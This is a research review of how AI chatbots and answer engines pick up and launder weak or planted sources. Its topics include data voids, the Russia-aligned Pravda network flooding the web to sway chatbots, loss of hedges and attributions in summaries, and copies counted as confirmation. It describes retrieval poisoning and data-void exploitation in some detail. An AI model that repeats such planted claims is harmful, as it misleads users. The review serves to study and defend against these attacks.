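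Huo's NPR report *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes another set of sites, whose owners are unknown. ChatGPT used them in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Some companies can evidently filter out such sites, at least once someone has noticed them.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

Planted pages do best in a data void, where few other pages address the question. A page only has to match the question better than the others do, so a single planted page can be chosen even when the search software and the model are working correctly.

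*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives an example from January 2025, when Russian state media reported that a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot training Ukrainian forces. The Danish Defence Command denied having any such instructor. Before the story, the name had appeared online mainly in reference to an obscure nineteenth-century emigrant, so searches for it returned almost nothing but the false report. Meta's chatbot and You.com, an AI search service, both repeated the claim as fact. But when NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which reporters had covered in many languages, nine correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

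Much of the evidence from Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, concerns the Pravda network of Russia-aligned websites. She says it has about 150 sites and publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, mainly to influence search engines and AI models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) first reported NewsGuard's March 2025 conclusion that the network was affecting major chatbots. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Sadeghi adds that journalists and researchers who ran similar tests found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, where fewer reliable sources compete with them.

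Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, sometimes in the role of a sceptic and sometimes as a believer. Non-credible websites made up 2.3 per cent of the rated sources for GPT-4o, 2.0 per cent for GPT-5, 1.1 per cent for Qwen Chat and 0.7 per cent for Perplexity. The believer's wording raised the rate only slightly, from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent for GPT-4o. On the war in Ukraine, GPT-4o's rate reached 4.6 per cent. About three quarters of the disinformation sources the four assistants cited on the war had ties to Russian propaganda.

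Part of the gap between a third and 2 per cent arises because NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a false claim, while Vykopal and colleagues counted cited sources. GPT-4o cited about 14 sources per conversation, so a small share of bad sources can affect many conversations. In the same data, 14 per cent of GPT-4o's conversations and 15 per cent of GPT-5's included at least one disinformation source. An assistant may also link to a Pravda page to say that it is wrong, so a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement.

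The choice of claims probably explains more. Every claim that Vykopal and colleagues used had already been fact-checked, so none was in a complete data void, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited a fact-checking site in about 89 per cent of conversations. The low rates are therefore good evidence about well-known falsehoods but weak evidence about a rumour on its first day. NewsGuard's one-third rate is no better as an estimate of what ordinary users encounter, because its analysts asked specifically about falsehoods the network had spread. Such an estimate would need a sample of real questions, which neither study has, and a count of how many had few reliable pages to answer them.

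### What a model does with a weak source

Retrieval determines which pages the model receives, but the model could still discount the weak ones. *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy) tests whether it does. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the test's documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could answer from memory. The documents imitate seven kinds of source, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the New York Times, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and an unattributed conspiratorial text. The model under test receives these documents, each labeled with its supposed source, along with irrelevant filler pages and instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

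In the first of three tasks, the only document that answers the question is unreliable, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one give different answers, and the model should give the reliable document's answer. In the third, the model writes one summary of a reliable and an unreliable document and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one. The table gives failure rates when the unreliable document imitates 4chan and the reliable one, if present, imitates *Britannica*.

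| Model (maker) | Only a 4chan text | 4chan contradicts *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

The contrast between the first two columns is the most useful result for understanding data voids. When a better source contradicted the forum post, o3 almost always chose the better source. When the post was its only source, o3 repeated it 99 times in 100, despite its instructions. The Norbury resident's chatbot also lacks a better source, and the sources it does have look like newspapers, which makes them less suspicious than a page with a 4chan label.

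When asked directly, all the models could identify the better sources. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source. But its final summary mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story, and the reader would have had no way of knowing that it came from fiction.

The third task measures something slightly different from laundering. The grader, a language model, checks whether the unreliable document's fact appears in the summary, so a summary that openly attributed the fact to a 4chan thread would apparently fail too. The synthetic documents are another weakness, since the models sometimes treated the information as possibly fictional. A version using 413 pairs of real news articles, with a contradictory detail inserted by software, gave higher failure rates of 28.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 24.0 per cent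 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There have been some signs of progress since then. In tests by Vykopal and colleagues, GPT-5's slower "thinking" mode cut the share of non-credible sources from 2.2 to 0.4 per cent. Claude Opus's success with the Veramoor date is another sign.

Consumer products were less reassuring in autumn 2026. The chatbots that gave NewsGuard only one warning in 168 answers were in public use at the time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked fake video that appeared on 20 October, a day after early voting began in Texas. The video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. A company's best model can weigh sources well while the free product most people use does not.

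### What a website's rating can't reveal

Nearly all studies of source choice rate the cited website, a method that largely fails to detect source laundering. Suppose raters gave national outlet D a score of 0.9, regional paper C 0.7, and site A and the social network 0.4 each. A chatbot that cites D and C for the contamination story would have an average source score of 0.8, while one that cites site A and the original post would average 0.4. An auditor who scores websites would prefer the first answer, though only the second lets the resident see that the story began with an anonymous post.

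The same problem affects the main finding about AI Overviews. They cite far fewer social media posts than appear on the first page of results, which Xu and colleagues reasonably count as a sign of quality. Citing a newspaper instead of a post is an improvement if the newspaper checked the post's claim, but if it only repeated the claim, the citation raises the score and hides the origin. Newsrooms sometimes do this, as in the articles whose only source was a Russian account's tweet.

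By NewsGuard's follow-up test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda websites, so an auditor who counted citations to the network would have recorded progress. But according to Sadeghi, the models still repeated the Russian claims and cited other propaganda sites for them. Blocking the network's addresses does not stop the claims it republished from circulating. If a respectable newspaper had repeated one of those claims and chatbots had cited it, the citations would have looked even more trustworthy.

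Checking claims against the cited text doesn't solve this either. Vykopal and colleagues combined the two methods and recorded whether each statement in an answer had support from a credible or a non-credible source. This test is stricter than either method alone and catches an answer that accurately repeats a propaganda site, but the Norbury answer would still pass. To find the problem, the auditor would have to trace D's claim back through C and B to site A and the post.

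Website scores can also underrate a source. If the water company announced a contamination on its Facebook page, a citation to that announcement would get Facebook's score of 0.407, less than half the score of an outlet that had merely copied the rumour.

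## Does the warning "unverified" survive summarization?

A resident who never opens the cited pages could still judge the Norbury rumour if the chatbot's answer kept the words that showed how weak it was. Suppose site A had published this sentence: "The Norbury water plant may be contaminated, according to an anonymous post, but the water company has not confirmed this." The hedge "may" expresses doubt, "according to an anonymous post" is the attribution, and the last clause gives the verification status. A summary can lose any of these and keep the rest.

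| What changes | Resulting summary | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The hedge goes | "The Norbury water plant is contaminated, according to an anonymous post, but the water company has not confirmed this." | The person who posted it was sure |
| The attribution goes | "The Norbury water plant may be contaminated, but the water company has not confirmed this." | Someone qualified suspects contamination |
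| The verification status goes | "The Norbury water plant may be contaminated, according to an anonymous post." | The company may have confirmed it since |
| The warning moves | "The Norbury water plant may be contaminated, according to an anonymous post. Two schools have switched to bottled water. The water company has not confirmed this." | The company has not confirmed what the schools did |

Losing the attribution launders the claim. The remaining hedge offers little protection, because "may be contaminated" without a source sounds like an engineer's cautious judgement. A warning that has been moved is the hardest to detect automatically, since a program that searches the summary for "not confirmed" will still find it.

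### Evidence from news

Few researchers have measured these losses on news, and apparently none has put a set of unverified rumours through a summarizer and counted the warnings that survived. The closest study is *Not Wrong, But Untrue* by Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them, about 300 documents on the US legal fight over TikTok, mostly news articles and legal papers. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support.

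The models rarely invented names or numbers. A more typical error was what Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Some answers kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but left out who saw it that way. The study shows that attributions disappear in news work, but not how often, because the 12 answers also include other errors, such as unfounded remarks about a document's intended audience. One author judged all the answers. Most of the sources were people speaking on the record, and a model is probably more likely to keep their names than a phrase like "an anonymous post".

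Other work on news measures related problems. The European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested four assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and found that they routinely misrepresented news. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation even after it had published fact checks of those claims. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, assistants attached a caveat to only 26.8 per cent of the unreliable planted content they cited or used. That figure concerns warnings a model should have added, whereas the Norbury question is whether a model keeps a warning it has received.

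*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) criticizes systems that summarize social media posts during disasters because they filter posts for relevance but don't assess whether the claims are plausible. An anonymous account's exaggeration can therefore get the same weight as an official observation. The paper bases this criticism on how the systems work and doesn't count their mistakes.

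### The Reddit Answers audit

The largest study of what happens to social media posts is *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026). It examines Reddit Answers, the forum's AI search tool, which combines posts and comments from across the site into one answer with short quotations and links. The researchers took 10,000 questions from real posts in 20 communities where people seek advice on matters such as money, health and family. They submitted all of them three times, about five hours apart, and downloaded the 14.68 million comments in the discussions behind the 30,000 answers.

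The tool tended to choose comments that were already prominent. Within a thread, the typical chosen comment scored higher than 91 per cent of the others, compared with 45 per cent for the typical unchosen comment. Of the chosen comments, 92 per cent replied directly to the original post, compared with 53 per cent of all comments. They were also posted earlier, at a median of 1.2 hours after the original post rather than 5.9. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 per cent of the total but only 0.5 per cent of those chosen.

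This selection could remove a warning before any rewriting begins. If a Norbury engineer replied six hours later that the plant was fine, her comment would have to overtake comments that had been collecting votes since the first hour. The tool also almost never used comments that moderators had pinned or marked as official. Leaving these out is usually sensible because they often just remind people of the rules, but a moderator would also use one to label a thread "unverified".

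When the tool then rewrote the comments it had chosen, first-person singular words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3 per cent of the words in the quoted comments to 0.06 per cent in the answers. Goyal and colleagues argue that this turns testimony ("this happened to me") into general advice ("this is what you could do"). Hedging words rose by 17 per cent, from 4.0 to 4.7 per cent of the text, and words expressing certainty fell by 14 per cent. The answers therefore sounded more cautious than the comments but gave fewer signs that they drew on one person's experience, and an auditor who counted only hedges such as "may" and "might" would have recorded an improvement.

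The fall in first-person words overstates the loss of attribution. A summary can attribute a claim without using "I", as in "one user wrote that her pipes had burst", and the tool's quotations link to the original comments. The questions were also requests for advice, not for information about rumours.

Answers to the same question varied considerably between runs, almost entirely because of retrieval. Pairs of runs drew on exactly the same posts 41.8 per cent of the time in the ten larger communities and 24.6 per cent in the ten smaller ones. When the posts were the same, the two answers were nearly identical in 89.6 per cent of pairs for the larger communities and 74.8 per cent for the smaller. When the posts differed, the answers almost never matched this closely. A resident of a small town might therefore see a sceptical thread reflected in one answer but not the next, so testing a question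 once can't establish whether the thread's warning survives.

Goyal and colleagues also put 1,000 of the questions to two general models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, through OpenAI's API. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations (0.4 per cent) led to Reddit. Official sites, such as those of the US tax authority and Britain's health service, were much more common. Xu and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews rarely cite Reddit either. If one of these systems repeats a claim that began in a Reddit thread, its link will probably lead to another page that repeated the claim. Reddit's share of citations may be higher for a local rumour, since official sites cover tax and vaccines but perhaps not this week's water in Norbury.

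### Spoken hedges and formal ones

Summaries can also change the style of hedges. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. One author had labelled 64 as fake, meaning false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers, and 10 as real. A language model then classified each video from its full transcript or a shortened version. It mistook one of the 64 fake videos for real when it used full transcripts, and 32 when it used summaries written by another model.

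The summaries contained fewer conversational hedges, such as "maybe" and "I feel that", and more formal ones, such as "it is considered that", but the increase was smaller than the loss. They also used more institutional and technical vocabulary, so a summary of a rambling talk by someone who was guessing could read like a health leaflet.

Wake and colleagues didn't test which of these changes misled the classifier, and part of the effect may have little to do with hedges. Given full transcripts, the model called 69 of the 74 videos fake, including six of the ten real ones. Given summaries, it correctly identified eight of the ten real videos. Shortening seems to have moved its verdicts towards "real" overall. The models were also small, and the summarizer dates from 2024. Still, anyone who uses AI to check claims should give it the original text, because a summary may omit signs of doubt.

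### Certainty in medicine and science

The most detailed counts come from medicine, because doctors choose their hedges carefully. A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but start treatment for "pneumonia." In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) labeled 9,184 mentions of conditions in 1,200 clinical documents with one of five levels of certainty, from "certain absent" to conditions that a doctor only planned to check for. Three models then summarized the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients.

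With ordinary instructions, the models left out about half or more of the conditions. When they mentioned a condition, they kept its original level of certainty in only 34 to 46 per cent of cases. In about two cases out of five, they removed the qualifying words and stated the condition as definite. A third of the marked mentions were plain denials such as "no pneumonia", so these figures don't measure hedges alone. Software marked the mentions, and reviewers found 82 per cent of a sample correct.

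Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested models on sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. When five models rewrote a scientific finding in the style of the New York Times, its certainty changed in 44 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9 per cent of cases, though their writers may have had other information.

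Rewriting one sentence as news is a severe test. When the models worked on whole abstracts, only 15 to 25 per cent of claims changed in certainty, though increases were three to eleven times as common as decreases. These figures are less reliable because nobody has checked the whole-document scoring against human judgements. Belem and colleagues also count phrases such as "according to" as signs of certainty, so their results combine lost hedges with lost attributions.

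A summary can keep its hedge and still make the claim broader. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers. It counted a summary as overgeneralized if it dropped a limit on who the result applied to, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. In one example, researchers found that certain doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

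DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 performed worst, overgeneralizing in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, while the Claude models stayed close to the originals. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Changing the tense is less serious than dropping a hedge. The experts were also writing for other doctors, so journalists might have done worse. Many of the overbroad claims still contained "may" or "suggests". In Norbury, the equivalent would be summarizing a post about brown water in one street as "Norbury's water may be contaminated".

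### Why the warnings disappear

Shortening a text doesn't fully explain the rise in certainty, although qualifications are easy to cut. Belem and colleagues found this by comparing texts of matched length. Du and colleagues found that models kept the original level of certainty more often in concise summaries for clinicians than in plain-language versions for patients. This also counts against length as the explanation, and the intended reader seems to matter as well.

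Researchers have also tested repeated rewriting. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased an X-ray sentence, its version was more certain than the original in 20 per cent of cases, rising to 40 per cent after it had paraphrased its own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite and later ones added little. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion also accumulates when models translate a text back and forth. Outlets A to D and the chatbot rewrote the Norbury post five times in all, but people wrote at least some of those versions, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a chain of people.

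Failure to recognize hedges doesn't fully explain why models lose them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the level of doubt in a passage, it was right 78.4 per cent of the time, but it kept that level in fewer than half of its summaries. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful connection between whether a model already believes a claim and whether it strengthens that claim.

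The most popular explanation for why summaries drop the warning is that developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters may prefer fluent, direct answers to hedged ones. Earlier research on question answering found that models used more confident language after this kind of training. The explanation remains untested for summaries, and testing it would require comparing the same model on a rewriting task before and after the training.

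Models may also have learned the habit from their training examples. Gangi Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues (2022) found in *SUMREN* that reported statements made up 45 per cent of the text in 633 news articles, yet the main datasets used to develop news summarizers largely ignored them. A model trained on those datasets would have had little practice tracking who said what. This too is a conjecture, and the datasets are older than today's models.

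### What reduces the loss

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve the source's uncertainty, which helps but leaves many errors. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompt: preserve the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and preserve the certainty. Together these cut the share of news rewrites that changed the certainty from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent. The third instruction did most to stop models from raising certainty more often than they lowered it, but about 40 per cent of the rewrites still raised or lowered it. In the clinical study, a similar prompt increased the share of certainty levels preserved by 7 to 19 percentage points, to 62.5 per cent at best.

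A vaguer request can backfire: when Peters and Chin-Yee told models "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of an overgeneralized summary almost doubled. They suggest that naming the error may have prompted it, but haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that models don't treat a general request for accuracy as an instruction to keep the limits on a claim. Summaries improved in the two studies where the prompt explicitly asked for uncertainty.

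The evidence on settings and models conflicts. At temperature 0, which makes a model's choice of words least random, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer overgeneralized summaries, while Belem and colleagues found 9 to 20 per cent more distortion. The studies measured different things, since a claim can become more certain without becoming broader, and they used different models and texts. The Claude models did best in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but in Belem and colleagues' study a small Claude model was among the two worst at preserving certainty when rewriting news.

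Another approach is to compare each sentence of the finished summary with its source and reject any whose certainty has changed. Belem and colleagues recommend this, as do Du and colleagues, but neither team tested it. The main difficulty is that people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When 129 people judged pairs of texts for Belem and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that served as judge came closer to the group's average view than a typical individual did. So an automatic check could probably catch "may" turning into "is", but people would still disagree about smaller shifts.

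Developers can also build the attribution into the summary's structure. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that splits each document into atomic claims, ties each claim to an exact quotation, and ends every sentence of the summary with references to those claims. On news articles, this raised the recall of attributions to several sources from 38 to 64 per cent. Hagar and colleagues saw a hint of the same benefit in NotebookLM, which cites passages. Two of its 15 answers had errors, compared with ten of 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini combined. A system could also store a claim's verification status separately from the text, so rewriting couldn't remove it.

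All these methods can preserve only what the model receives. If a model receives only national outlet D's story and perfectly preserves the story's level of certainty, it will report the contamination as firmly as D did.

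## Are copies of one claim counted as confirmation?

An answer engine could preserve every hedge in the four Norbury articles and still mislead the resident by counting them as four pieces of evidence when they all come from one post. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes.

### The odds in Norbury

The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

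Suppose the chance of contamination was 10 per cent before anyone posted anything, and such a post is three times as likely to appear if the water is contaminated as if it is clean. The post raises the odds of contamination from 1:9 to 3:9, or 1:3. The effect of the articles from A, B, C and D depends on how the resident treats them.

| Treatment of the evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
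|---|---|---|---|
| The post and four articles are independent | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| The four articles are copies of the post | 1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| The articles are copies, but D also rang the water company, which confirmed the contamination | 1/9 × 3 × 10 | 10 to 3 | 77% |

A copy has a factor of 1 because, once the post exists, site A is equally likely to repeat it whether the water is clean or contaminated. The same is true of the sites that copied A. One phone call by D is therefore stronger evidence than all four articles.

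All the numbers are invented, and their exact values matter less than several of the assumptions behind them. A factor of 1 applies only if no outlet used any judgement. If each editor had some local knowledge and was 10 per cent more likely to run the story when it was true, the four copies would together multiply the odds by about 1.5, and the probability would be 33 per cent. The factor of 10 for the phone call applies only if the company looked at its own tests, since a press officer who had only seen the post would add no evidence.

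Multiplying the factors also requires the sources' errors to be unrelated, which is stricter than requiring them to have learned of the claim separately. Five residents on five streets might each post about brown water without seeing the others' posts. But if the water company was flushing its pipes that day, that one harmless cause could explain all five posts, and multiplying by 3 five times would overstate the danger.

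Many real cases lie between copying and independence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65 per cent of the time. They are worth three if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

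### What repetition does to a model's answer

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the matched pairs they examined were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated material. The search missed reworded copies, so the true share is higher.

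They then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could know the answer, and attributed reports of each claim to invented outlets. Each model had to say whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
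|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

Three reprints greatly increased how often the two small models, Llama and phi4, accepted a claim, and a note explaining that the reprints came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so repetition could raise its acceptance only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims after three identical reports than after one, though the difference could be chance. It accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, the condition closest to Norbury, where each outlet rewrote the story.

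With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims. Three copies of a report provide the same evidence as one, so it should have accepted about 64 per cent, as it did after a single report. It also rejected true claims about invented people when they carried the note. The model apparently took the note as a warning against the claim. A "single source" label could therefore lead a model to discard accurate news.

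The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the table measures how persuasive the reports were, not how well the models detect lies. Attributing the reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC didn't raise acceptance, and when the reports were identical, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims with those attributions. The number of outlets affected the small models, and Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

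In *The SMeL Test*, most models preferred an encyclopaedia to a forum post that contradicted it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, show how fragile such a preference is. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or organization. With one table from a government agency and one from a social media account, the models tended to choose the agency's version. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in different ways:

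- When two accounts each supplied the same table, all the models switched to the social media version. Their answers moved by 34 percentage points on average.
- When one account's table simply appeared twice, the answers moved by 30 points, although nobody new had agreed with it.
- When a single table named both accounts as its sources, the answers moved by only 6 points, and the models stayed with the agency.

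The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. Answer engines face the same problem because the passages they receive may repeat one another. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success training a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect by up to 79 per cent. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to chatbots that reason before answering.

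*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used real web pages and contested questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The data set has 1,635 questions and 15,058 passages. Four models first answered without passages and then received passages that opposed their answer. Paraphrases of a single passage changed the answer more often (70 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the model) than distinct passages did (63 to 68 per cent).

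Paraphrases were weaker in one respect. When a model changed its answer, it had needed 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases on average, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct passages. Naphade had also removed the web addresses and dates, so the models had little chance of noticing that passages shared a source. Asking the model afterwards would not have exposed the problem either, since Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the passage that had influenced it most on only 26 per cent of the questions where Naphade checked.

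Telling a model that most people agree with a claim sways it less than repeating the text does. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) analyses 220,000 answers by four models to multiple-choice questions, some of which included a sentence attributing a particular wrong answer to someone. On the paper's measure of deference, the models scored 41.1 per cent when the wrong answer was attributed to an expert and 12.5 per cent when it was attributed to the majority. If the pattern holds for news, an article that says "local media report contamination" would sway a model less than the local articles themselves.

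### Recognizing a common origin

A model may count several reports as separate evidence even when it can identify their shared origin. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) shows this in medicine, where researchers often publish several papers on one clinical trial. Models gave too much credit to papers from the same trial even when they could identify the shared origin in a separate task. A later paper may contain new results, so these papers aren't copies, but they all depend on the same patients.

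Newer models can calculate how much weight to give related reports almost perfectly when they have the necessary facts. Shao and colleagues gave models puzzles with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each made three reports. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly the reports from one source depended on one another, so every puzzle had an exact solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of that solution in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three copied reports from one source nearly as much weight as three independent reports.

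In part of the test, the researchers replaced the exact degree of dependence with one of four verbal levels. Opus 5.5 then came that close to the exact solution in 319 of 998 puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. An answer engine that retrieves the Norbury articles receives neither a number nor a verbal level. The better models would probably get the Norbury sum right if someone told them that B copied A, but finding that out is the difficult part.

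### Scoring sources by their agreement

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a method called Truthful Text Summarization, which removes unreliable sources before the final summary. It uses no list of trusted websites, and it aims to make honest reporting the best way for a website to get into AI summaries. It has five steps:

1. The software divides the retrieved documents into two random groups and has a model summarize each group.
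2. A model splits each summary into atomic claims. The software judges every source on claims from the other group's summary, so that no source can write its own test.
3. A model records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
4. The software scores each source by how well its positions match those of the other sources, beyond what chance would produce.
5. It drops sources that score below a threshold (0.06 in the experiments) and writes a new summary from the rest.

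In step 4, the main step, the software calculates how often each pair of sources takes the same position on the same claim. It then subtracts how often one source's position on a claim matches the other's position on a different claim. Two sources that support every claim match equally often in both comparisons, so they score zero.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if two sources' errors are independent, the pair's expected score is 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *c*₁*c*₂ × *t*₁*t*₂. Here *p* is the share of claims that are true, *c* is the chance that a source takes a position on a claim, and *t* is how much more often it endorses true claims than false ones. If a source endorses true and false claims equally often, its *t* is zero, and so is the expected score of any pair that includes it.

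In tests with seven sources per question, two of which gave a wrong answer, the method raised the share of summaries with the right answer from 25.1 to 72.3 per cent on one set of questions and from 15.6 to 77.1 per cent on another. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported produced the right answer in about 38 per cent of summaries on both sets. When the researchers added four sources that contradicted every claim, simple majority scoring rewarded those sources, while the new method gave them scores near zero.

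Copies, however, agree on each claim because they repeat the same text, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the system retrieves the four Norbury articles and a notice from the water company, and judges all five on the same four claims.

| Claim | Each of the four outlets | Water company |
|---|---|---|
| The plant is contaminated | Supports | Contradicts |
| Residents should avoid tap water | Supports | Contradicts |
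| The tap water is safe to drink | Contradicts | Supports |
| The plant is running normally | Contradicts | Supports |

Any two outlets agree on every claim, so their agreement rate is 1. Their positions on two different claims match a third of the time, and subtracting that gives the pair a score of 2/3. An outlet and the company never agree on the same claim, but their positions on different claims match two thirds of the time, so that pair scores −2/3. Averaged over its four peers, each outlet scores 1/3 and the company scores −2/3. Whether the water was clean or contaminated, the software would keep all four copies and drop the only source that had tested it.

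If the system retrieved only the four articles, they would probably all support every claim on the list, so all four would score zero and the software would drop them. But it would also drop four articles from newsrooms that had each investigated and reached the same conclusion.

Jiang and colleagues state that they make this assumption to separate informative agreement from agreement due to copying, and they rely on an earlier filter to handle near-duplicates. Text-similarity filters catch reprints well, but the one Metales and colleagues tested missed every article that a language model had reworded.

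The experiments don't test the assumption either. The four reliable sources for each question were paraphrases of the same reference answer, so they were copies of one document. The method found them because they agreed, and it would presumably have favoured four paraphrases of a false document just as strongly.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that operators could also give more weight to agreement with reputable sources. That might protect the water company's notice, but it would also give more weight to agreement with national outlet D. The score also doesn't reflect whether D phoned the company. If D alone reported the company's confirmation, no other outlet would address that claim, so D's score would not rise, even though the confirmation raised the probability from 25 to 77 per cent.

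### Checking across platforms

Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, describe a system for correcting finished summaries, based on the journalist's rule of seeking corroboration. A model extracts up to ten claims from the summary. For each claim, the software gathers the first 2,000 characters of the original article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles, and five web search results. Two models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read all the evidence and rate how far it contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average rating is above 0.5, another model changes the few words that seem wrong. The process can run up to three times.

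The measured gain is very small. Xie and Ni tested 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a planted error. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100, and from 67 to 69 for the summaries with errors. When they replaced the model that does the rewriting, the system made no changes, and its results on the other automatic measures differed by at most two points. Three human raters found the corrected versions of 50 summaries more reliable (4.08 versus 3.72 on a five-point scale), which is hard to reconcile with the system leaving most summaries unchanged.

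Xie and Ni designed the system to catch errors that a model introduces, such as a wrong name or date, and source laundering introduces none. A summary of D's article would say that the Norbury plant is contaminated, and the article would support it. Wikipedia would probably have nothing about it, but the web search would return A, B and C, which also support the claim. Both models would rate the contradiction near zero, and the claim would pass, apparently corroborated by two platforms. The models' agreement would add little evidence, since both read the same pages.

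Even a claim without any evidence would pass, because the system rates it exactly 0.5 and corrects only claims rated above that. Xie and Ni acknowledge that their method doesn't take the reliability of the evidence into account. It also doesn't check whether the web results derive from the original article. Checking different platforms is useful when they hold different information, but a widespread rumour is likely to be on several of them.

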